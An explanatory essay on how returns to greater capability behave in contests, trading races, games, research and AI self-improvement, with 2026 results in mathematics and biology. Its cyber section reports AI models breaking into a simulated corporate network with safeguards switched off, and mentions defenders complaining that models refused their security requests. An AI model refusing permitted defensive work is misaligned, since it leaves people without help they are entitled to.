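first contestant's chance of winning = a / (a + b)

Equal contestants each win half the time. If one doubles its ability, its chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but if the rival then does the same, both return to 1/2. Only the ratio of their abilities matters, so if the prize is £1 million, gaining a 10 per cent lead over a previously equal rival raises a contestant's expected winnings by about £24,000, whether the two are beginners or a thousand times better than any human.

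Because the rival also improves, a contestant's next improvement is as valuable as the last, and returns do not saturate. They would saturate if the rival's ability stayed at 1, since raising the contestant's ability from 10 to 100 would then raise its chance of winning only from 91 to 99 per cent.

Society gains nothing from this effort if the firms would all have done the job equally well. Suppose two identical firms compete for a £1 million prize, and each pound buys the same amount of ability. Each firm would spend £250,000, because spending another pound would raise its expected winnings by less than a pound. Ten identical firms would spend £90,000 each, or £900,000 in total.

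Some contests do benefit other people. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a contest that may have no winner, a model economists have applied to patent races. The first contestant's chance of winning becomes a / (s + a + b), where a and b are the contestants' abilities and s is the difficulty of the problem. If all three equal 1, the chance that nobody makes the discovery is 1/3. If both contestants double their ability, it falls to 1/5, so society is more likely to get the invention even though neither contestant has gained on the other.

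Contests also differ in how strongly ability decides the result. We can model this by setting the first contestant's chance of winning to a^m / (a^m + b^m), where a and b are the two contestants' abilities and a larger m gives ability more influence.

| m | Chance of winning if 10% more able | Chance of winning if twice as able |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
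| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |

When m is close to zero, the contest is a lottery. As m grows, even a tiny lead comes to guarantee victory.

Other versions of the formula use the difference between the contestants instead of the ratio. A one-unit lead is then worth as much at 101 to 100 as at 2 to 1, whereas in the ratio version it is worth almost nothing at 101 to 100. It is therefore hard to predict from theory alone whether a small lead will stay valuable as machines improve.

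### Superstar pay

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why people who are only slightly more talented than their rivals can earn far more. Customers can't make up for lower quality by buying more, since two mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. And a performer can reach a huge audience at little extra cost through recordings or broadcasts. If a million people each buy one £10 album and all slightly prefer the same singer, that singer's album brings in £10 million and the runner-up's brings in nothing.

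High stakes can have the same effect as a large audience. A company fighting a £100 million lawsuit gains £1 million on average from a lawyer who raises its chance of winning by one percentage point.

Moshe Adler notes in *Stardom and Talent* (2005) that economists disagree about how talent is related to success. In his theory, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with others, so one of several equally good singers can become a star through early luck.

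A 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts supports parts of both theories. Over 14,000 people chose songs to download from the same list. Some were split into eight groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could become hits in one group and fail in another. A star's income is therefore poor evidence of how much the market pays for a little more talent.

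### Races between trading firms

Some decisions on stock exchanges are already so easy for a computer that more intelligence would add nothing. When the price of US share futures jumps in Chicago, every fast trading firm knows that related investments elsewhere are briefly mispriced. The first firm to reach the exchange trades at the old price, and the others get nothing. Economists call this latency arbitrage. The leading firms no longer differ in capability on these trades, so they compete on speed.

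Ordinary exchange records don't show these races because they leave out the losers' failed orders. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies on 43 days between August and October 2015. These included notices to traders whose orders arrived too late.

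The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at effectively the same time. At least one had to be trying to trade at that price, but others could be trying to cancel their own offers before someone took them. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. Two messages counted as simultaneous if the second arrived before its sender could have reacted to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the researchers capped it at 500.

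The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Together the races lasted 0.043 seconds a day but included about 22 per cent of the trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They also suffered most of the defeats, as we'd expect in a contest between near equals. A firm slightly too slow to compete with them would win almost nothing, so m is very high here.

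Races in the UK were worth only about £2 on average, but about £60 million a year in total. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion in 2018 (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They assume that other exchanges resemble London's in 2015, and they leave out bonds, currencies and futures, so the total for all markets could be higher.

The fast firms take this money from traders who are too slow to withdraw out-of-date offers. To cover their losses, these traders leave a wider gap between the prices at which they offer to buy and sell shares, which makes trading more expensive for investors such as pension funds. The researchers calculate that ending the races would reduce this cost by 17 per cent, or by 7 to 42 per cent under other definitions of a race.

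Most of the $5 billion moves from some traders to others, so it doesn't measure waste. The money firms spend to win it is wasted, for example on microwave links between cities and on engineers who could be doing something more useful. The study doesn't measure this spending, but competition could push it up to most of the $5 billion.

Earlier research suggests that the available profit doesn't shrink as firms get faster. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim found in 2015 that the median duration of one common opportunity of this kind fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the profit from each opportunity hardly changed. The public got correct prices 90 milliseconds sooner, which is worth almost nothing to someone saving for retirement.

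A change in the rules could end these returns. Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then fill them all at a single price. A lead of a few microseconds would then rarely matter, and firms would have to compete by offering better prices.

### A prize that ran out

Prediction markets reward people who forecast better than other bettors. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of an AI forecasting company said he had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one such market. Asked whether he could repeat this, which would have meant turning $2 million into more than $100 billion, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

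A bettor can win only what other people are willing to bet. Each bet on an underpriced outcome also raises its price, so the opportunity disappears as the bettor exploits it. New questions and new bettors bring in more money, but a better forecaster can't make them arrive faster.

Much of the $2 million may have come from betting faster and on more markets, rather than from more accurate forecasts. Scott Alexander points out that a person might need hours to find and analyse a mispriced market, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

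### Games with a best possible strategy

In some contests, greater ability eventually stops helping, even against a rival who keeps improving. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every two-player game with a finite number of strategies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, has a fixed value. One player has a strategy that guarantees at least this value on average, and the other has a strategy that concedes no more. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, and a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability will break even in the long run against any opponent, however intelligent.

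Computers have come very close to this limit in one form of poker. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. No opponent, including any future AI, could beat it by as much as a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand on average. If the big blind is £10, that is less than a penny per hand.

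The safest strategy earns less against a weak player than one that exploits that player's mistakes. If someone plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, an opponent who chooses at random breaks even, but one who always chooses paper wins a tenth of the stake per game on average. A more intelligent player can therefore keep earning more as long as opponents make mistakes that are hard to spot. Von Neumann's guarantee doesn't extend to games with three or more players, where two can act in ways that hurt the third.

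Chess has a fixed value too, but the game is too large for anyone to have calculated it. Most experts think that perfect play leads to a draw, and the strongest programs draw most of their games. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, its program AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew 839. Organisers of the leading computer tournaments now start games from unbalanced positions, because otherwise too few games would have a winner. Frequent draws leave a better program with few extra games to win, though they don't prove that play is nearly perfect, since two programs could share the same weaknesses.

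Chess programs can still increase their lead over people. According to Astral Codex Ten, when computers first overtook the best humans, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the humans back in front. Computers can now give a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. Progress has slowed slightly, though not enough to show a plateau. But a larger lead adds nothing in an ordinary game against a person, because the computer would win anyway.

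### Inventing new moves

Competitors in business or war can often add new moves to the game. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, while paper covers it and wins. If only one player may use the well, that player can win an average of one-ninth of the stake per game, even against an opponent who plays perfectly. This advantage disappears once the opponent may use the well too.

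The inventor's reward therefore depends on the size of the advantage and on how long rivals take to copy it. At £1 a game, the well is worth about £11 if the opponent needs 100 games to adopt it, and about £1.10 if they need ten. More intelligent rivals will probably copy faster, so each invention may earn less as AI spreads. Returns stay open-ended only if there are always more moves to find and intelligence helps find them.

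### Attack and defence in computer networks

Attackers and defenders of computer networks can both find new moves. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models attack using simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model had never done. The figures below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

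| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute hadn't planted a weakness for the models to find. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% between one model and the next. It can't rise further on this test, but GPT-6.2 Astra still cut the time and cost by more than half. At less than half the price, a criminal could afford to attack more companies.

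The models had some advantages that real attackers might not have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test measures ability against an opponent who doesn't respond, so it can't show how often an attacker would succeed against defenders using equally good AI.

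Harder targets leave room for improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 per cent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

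A lead in this contest may last only months. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then beat that trend. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders in the institute's 2025 tests. The institute has since found a smaller gap, but cautions that this finding doesn't show whether open models will match the leaders' latest gains.

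Defenders can benefit from getting a model first. In August 2026 OpenAI gave approved security teams a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Many defenders had complained that AI models refused their requests. If a team finds and fixes a flaw before attackers find it, an attacker who gets the same model later will gain nothing from looking for that flaw.

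If a company never changed its software, the software would contain a limited number of flaws, and returns to both attack and defence would eventually saturate. But companies keep adding software and connecting new devices. Returns will not saturate if this creates flaws faster than AI removes them. AI could increase or reduce the number of flaws overall, since it writes much of the new code as well as checking it.

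### Lawsuits, business and war

There is good evidence that better lawyers change results. Philadelphia courts assigned one in five murder defendants to the public defender's office, effectively at random, and gave the others a private lawyer paid by the court. James Anderson and Paul Heaton found in 2012 that the public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19 per cent and expected time in prison by 24 per cent. But the public defenders worked in teams and had investigators, while the private lawyers earned low flat fees, so the difference reflects resources and incentives as well as ability. The study also doesn't show what would happen if the prosecutors improved.

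If AI improved both sides' lawyers equally, the improvements could cancel out in court. Society might still gain, because two sides that can predict a verdict accurately have less reason to pay for a trial. Society would also likely gain if better arguments on both sides helped judges reach correct decisions.

Business strategy is less like a fixed contest, because firms can gain at their customers' expense without beating each other. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where there were only two stations, profit margins rose when both adopted them, but not when only one did. Both stations made more money and drivers paid higher prices, whereas under the contest formula the second station's adoption should have cancelled the first one's advantage.

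Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya strategic advice from an AI based on GPT-4. On average, it made no difference to their results. Owners who were already doing well improved, while struggling owners did worse, possibly because they asked for help with harder problems. The experiment used only one model, so we can't tell from it whether a more capable one would have helped more.

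The returns to a military invention can be temporary, as they were for the metal foil used against radar in the Second World War. British and German scientists had each discovered that strips of foil dropped from aircraft would confuse radar, but both sides held back from using them for fear that the other would copy the idea. When Britain first used the foil, over Hamburg in July 1943, it lost 12 of 791 bombers that night, far fewer than usual. Germany changed its tactics within weeks, and British losses began to rise again.

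Evidence on AI in combat comes mostly from simulations with fixed rules. In a 2020 contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The AI received its opponent's exact position at all times, which a real pilot wouldn't have. A dogfight also tests quick reactions more than planning.

The value of better military planning is much harder to measure. Wars are rare, and the side with the better plan may also have more troops, better weapons or easier ground to defend. War games can hold these factors equal by having planners with weaker and stronger AI command the same forces. But the umpires have to decide in advance what each weapon can do, so a planner who thinks of a new use for one might get no credit.

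## Research and discovery

A discovery can benefit everyone, whereas the winner of a lawsuit or a trading race gains mostly at the loser's expense. Suppose a chemist finds a way to make a battery £1 cheaper. The idea is worth £1 million a year if factories make a million batteries a year, and £1 billion if they make a billion. Economists call such an idea non-rival because one factory can use it without leaving any less for the others. Even a small improvement in the ability to find ideas can therefore be very valuable.

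There is no known limit to the supply of ideas. Work on a single question can saturate, since a second proof of a theorem doesn't make it any truer, but answers raise new questions, and researchers can combine old ideas in new ways. This makes research the leading candidate for open-ended returns, though not a certain one, because an endless supply of ideas would be of little use if each took far longer to find than the last.

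### Benjamin Jones's model

In Benjamin Jones's model, which divides research tasks between machines and people, the rate of progress is

Ż = ζ·Z^φ × [average of r^θ]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram, and Ż is its improvement per year. Each task has an output r, and ζ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises.

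The strength of the bottlenecks depends on θ. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine raises the output of one to 1,000. If θ were 1, the formula would give the ordinary average, and progress would be about 500 times as fast. If θ is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and progress only doubles. θ is the same exponent as ρ in the formula for the whole economy, so a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1/2.

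In this model, AI can speed up research by raising the automation share or by becoming more productive at the tasks it already does. A laboratory with a fixed budget then moves money from tasks that have become cheap to those that are still expensive. Jones puts the share of research spending that doesn't go to people's pay at about a third. With θ = −1, if all the machines this money pays for became infinitely productive, progress would be 1/(1 − 1/3)² = 2.25 times as fast.

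That is generous to AI, because the same third also pays for buildings, microscopes and electricity. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

The gains also shrink as machines become more productive. At first, making machines 1 per cent more productive speeds up research by about 0.33 per cent. Once they are a hundred times as productive, another 1 per cent speeds it up by only about 0.05 per cent.

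The ceiling rises quickly when machines also take over work that people do now. The table uses Jones's formula with θ = −1 and his assumption that machines start with half the tasks and a third of the spending.

| Share of people's tasks automated | Machines no more productive | 10 times | 100 times | Infinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
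| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

By the time machines are a hundred times as productive, almost all of the possible gain has been achieved in the top row, but most of it is still to come in the bottom row. Jones concludes that a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of people's research tasks, however good it is at the rest.

The formula gives a limit of 225 only if telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely productive along with AI. If half of machine spending goes to equipment that doesn't improve, the limit is about 18.

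Jones's "machine intelligence" is broader than capability, since a machine that does the same work twice as fast also counts as twice as productive. A more capable system may also do new tasks, which moves research down the table as well as across it. The limit of 2.25 therefore applies only to machines that get better at their present tasks without taking on new ones.

### Where the value of θ comes from

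Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ in 2019 from teams of scientists and inventors. They scored individuals by how often other people cited their work, then compared team members' scores with the citations to their joint work. A team's result was usually close to the harmonic mean of its members' scores. If one member's work typically gets 10 citations and the other's gets 100, their joint paper would typically get about 18, while the ordinary average of their scores is 55. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every one of the hundreds of fields they studied, and about −1 in the median field.

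This is a weak basis for predictions about AI, because the study compared people, not machines. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote but argues that the same principles apply. But a team member isn't the same thing as a task. Two co-authors may both work on the analysis, and a famous scientist may give little time to a project with a junior colleague. The joint paper would then resemble the junior colleague's other work even if no task was a bottleneck. The differences between scientists are also tiny compared with the improvements in the table.

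Jones's second argument is based on tools that already far exceed human ability. Telescopes and microscopes reveal what no person could see unaided, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but none of them has sped up the wider field in proportion. In a discussion of his paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall observes that particle physicists still do a large share of the important tasks themselves, despite enormous gains in computing. These examples are good evidence against a θ near 1, but they aren't enough to tell whether θ is −1 or −0.5. The difference matters because, with 90 per cent of people's tasks automated and infinitely productive machines, the limit is 58 if θ is −2, 225 if it is −1 and 3,375 if it is −0.5.

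### Fields that are mostly thought

Jones expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design far more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at everything except some physical tasks that now take a fraction q of a field's spending. With θ at −1, research could speed up by at most a factor of 1/q². A field that spends 5 per cent of its budget on such tasks could progress up to 400 times as fast, and one that spends half could progress up to four times as fast.

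Returns also depend on the supply of data. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe AI as a tool for searching large numbers of possible combinations. They expect its returns to differ between biology, which has plenty of data, and physics, which has few unexplained observations. They also expect returns to differ between the stages of a project. For example, AlphaFold strongly aids design, while tools that help scientists choose a question have subtler effects.

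### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

Mathematics needs almost no equipment, and AI has advanced faster there than in any laboratory science. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample. According to EPRINC (2026), the model received only a precise statement of the problem and needed about 32 hours of computing, which cost roughly $1,000. Mathematicians then checked and improved the proof, and EPRINC regards this checking as the main bottleneck.

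The next problem to be solved was the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if a function built from polynomials passes a certain test, another set of polynomials can reverse it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved it using Claude Fable 5 after a colleague suggested the problem. Checking a disproof like this can be much easier than finding it, because mathematicians only have to confirm that one function passes the test and that no polynomials can reverse it.

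On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

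Computer checking has shown mathematicians that the hypothesis is true, but they can't yet learn much from the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". If new ideas usually come from understanding old proofs, people will get less from this one than from a shorter proof of the same fact. A later AI might shorten it, or use it without any person understanding it.

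In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption in theoretical computer science about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver of a 3-SAT puzzle must set variables to true or false so that a set of short conditions all hold. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments now need a different basis.

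These successes are little guide to how often AI fails, because people rarely announce the problems it couldn't solve. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system did on a full set of 67 problems that mathematicians gave it in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known answer to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians said that an expert might have obtained any single result with a few months' work.

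The move from small improvements in 2025 to results on famous conjectures in 2026 suggests that returns to capability in mathematics are still high. But companies also used more computing power on the problems, and some expert mathematicians worked closely with the models, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### Elliptic curves and the limits of searching

Even successful AI may leave questions unanswered, as a search for unusual elliptic curves shows. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians are interested in the points whose coordinates are each a whole number or a fraction. They can construct new points from old ones by drawing lines, and the curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

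| Date | Highest known rank (at least) | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 24 | Martin and McMillen |
| 2006 | 28 | Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| August 2026 | 31 | Alpöge and Howell, using Claude |
| Autumn 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li |

The record of 28, set in 2006, stood for nearly two decades. Quanta Magazine (2024) asked whether this meant that ranks are limited or just that the search is difficult. The new records show that 28 was not the limit, just as the plateau in predicting protein shapes was not a limit.

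Alpöge and Ava Howell used a fairly simple AI prompt to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days, although both already knew the field well (Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*). In August 2026, Michael Rubinstein used Claude and Grok to reconstruct the equation behind Elkies's 2006 record, which nobody had done before. Elkies (2026), in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, explains that he had never published the equation and expected others to reconstruct it as a difficult exercise. Alpöge and Howell's curves don't come from that equation, but Quanta Magazine reported in November that the searches used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

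*Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026) describes a curve of rank 32, which raises the record again but doesn't settle whether ranks have an upper limit. Each new curve proves only that ranks go at least that high. Proving that a limit does or doesn't exist requires a general argument, and faster searching won't necessarily lead to one.

### A disputed discovery in biology

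In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person if an agent works at human speed.

Other researchers disputed how much of the discovery was Claude's. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, who called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York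 Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case is weaker evidence of what AI can discover alone.

As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. To find out, biologists would have to make the enzymes, test what they act on and see whether they work in living cells. A gene-editing tool would also need to work in human cells without damaging other genes, and a treatment would need clinical trials. Scientists noticed the DNA pattern behind CRISPR in 1987 and showed in 2012 that the system could be used to cut chosen pieces of DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment in 2023. Faster database searches shorten only the beginning of this process.

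### More discoveries and more economic value

A result can be important to scientists but have almost no effect on the economy. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, for example, but it already finds them with tests whose chance of error is negligible, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not noticeably improve it.

Many of the new algorithms are too slow to use. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) lists the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among a group of recent AI results and says that most of them appear to be "galactic", meaning that they beat existing methods only on impossibly large problems. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and a new one takes 10²⁰ × n. The new method is faster only when n is above 10²⁰, where it needs more than 10⁴⁰ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take far longer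 than the age of the universe to finish.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes two more examples from November 2026. Anthropic found an algorithm that could break a little-used form of encryption, but only on a quantum computer with more quantum bits than atoms in the known universe. Anthropic and OpenAI also proved, within hours of each other, that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Complexity theorists had wanted to know this since 1979, but for now it matters mostly to them. The near tie also shows how private and social returns to research can differ, because each company had a reason to race for the credit, but the public would have had the answer a few hours later anyway.

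Research with little economic value today can become valuable later. Number theory had few practical uses until the 1970s, when it became the basis of widely used encryption. The open question of whether P equals NP could also matter directly, because NP includes many practical problems whose answers are easy to check but may be hard to find. A fast, usable method for solving all of them would be worth a great deal, while a proof that none exists would change much less for businesses, which already manage without one.

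Useful ideas can also go unused for a long time. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that barriers to implementation will continue to hold ideas back, and notes that the world has already added many researchers. Benjamin Jones adds that bottlenecks in the wider economy limit the effect of any gain within a field, as in Chad Jones's example of infinite software.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

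In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth research produced with the number of researchers it took. Their best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher, measured as percentage growth, had therefore fallen by about 7 per cent a year. Bloom and his co-authors also found declines in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

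In Benjamin Jones's model, this corresponds to a φ below 1. If research effort stays the same, the growth rate Ż/Z is proportional to Z^(φ − 1), so each advance makes the next percentage point of growth harder to achieve. When φ is below zero, the absolute gains shrink too.

Suppose productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, and AI suddenly makes research ten times as effective but then stops improving. Growth jumps to 20 per cent, then falls as productivity rises. The table shows how quickly it falls. The estimates by Bloom and his co-authors imply a φ of about 0.8 for computer chips and about −2 for the whole US economy.

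| φ | Growth once productivity has doubled | Productivity when growth is back to 2% | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% | 100,000 times as high | 225 |
| 0 | 10% | 10 times as high | 45 |
| −2 | 2.5% | 2.2 times as high | 15 |

In the last row, a tenfold improvement in research raises productivity to 2.2 times its starting level in 15 years. Without AI, and with the same number of researchers, it would have risen to only 1.24 times that level. The gain is large and lasting, but if productivity had kept growing at the first year's 20 per cent, it would be about 20 times as high by then.

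Whether AI would face the same decline depends on why ideas have become harder for people to find. One explanation is that researchers take the easy ideas first. If so, a more intelligent machine would find the remaining ideas sooner than people could, but it would still take the easier ones first and be left with the harder ones.

Another explanation is that knowledge has outgrown what one person can learn. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. Scientists now spend longer in training and specialise more narrowly, so they may miss connections between fields. AI can absorb far more of the literature than any person, so it might remove much of this burden. Progress could then be faster than the historical value of φ implies, since that value partly reflects the limits of human memory and working lives.

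The table also assumes that AI improves only once. If the amount or quality of research done by AI kept growing, it could offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas for as long as that growth continued. Chipmakers did this for more than forty years by hiring more and more researchers.

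## AI research on AI and the prospect of takeoff

AI research employs far fewer people than medicine or accountancy, but its results can raise the intelligence applied to every other task. If a researcher finds a way to run an AI model on half as many chips, payroll offices and drug laboratories can run the model more cheaply. The AI company can also run twice as many copies of the model on the chips it already owns and have them look for the next improvement. AI research, unlike chipmaking, might therefore supply its own extra researchers.

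A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research that improves AI. It can happen only if each improvement adds enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not. If improvements become harder to find, progress could slow down even while each machine designs a better one.

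Eliezer Yudkowsky's central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) was how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, which he called the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". One of his arguments was that human brains are over three times the size of chimpanzees' and people have achieved vastly more, which suggests that returns to better brains didn't fall sharply over that range. But our ancestors didn't design their own larger brains, so human evolution is weak evidence of how hard it would be for a mind to improve itself.

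### The feedback equation

Economists' models describe both halves of the loop. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, and let R be the amount of research. Then

growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

The constant c sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It equals 1 − φ, where φ is the exponent in the earlier formula for research in general.

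If a fixed number of people do all the research, growth slows as A rises. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

The table shows one case of each, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time taken if β = 0.5 | Time taken if β = 1.5 |
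|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |

When β is 0.5, efficiency doubles so quickly that it would become infinite after 41 months. No real process can do this, so some limit outside the equation would have to slow the growth first. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect such limits to bend the curve into an S-shape, but say nobody knows when they would start to matter.

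When β is 1.5, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. Efficiency still rises 26-fold in ten years, compared with 1,024-fold if it doubled every year. AI research can therefore bring large improvements even without a takeoff.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. A ratio above 1 means growth would speed up. If research and efficiency have both grown steadily, the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year while AI companies' staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

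Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an earlier estimate from computer chess. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought produced two more, one with Thomas Houlden and one with Daniel Eth. Ho also worked with Parker Whitfill on language models and computer vision. The figures below come from Tadepalli's comparison.

| Researchers | Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
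|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | not given | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All but one of the ranges include 1, so these estimates can't settle whether growth would speed up or slow down.

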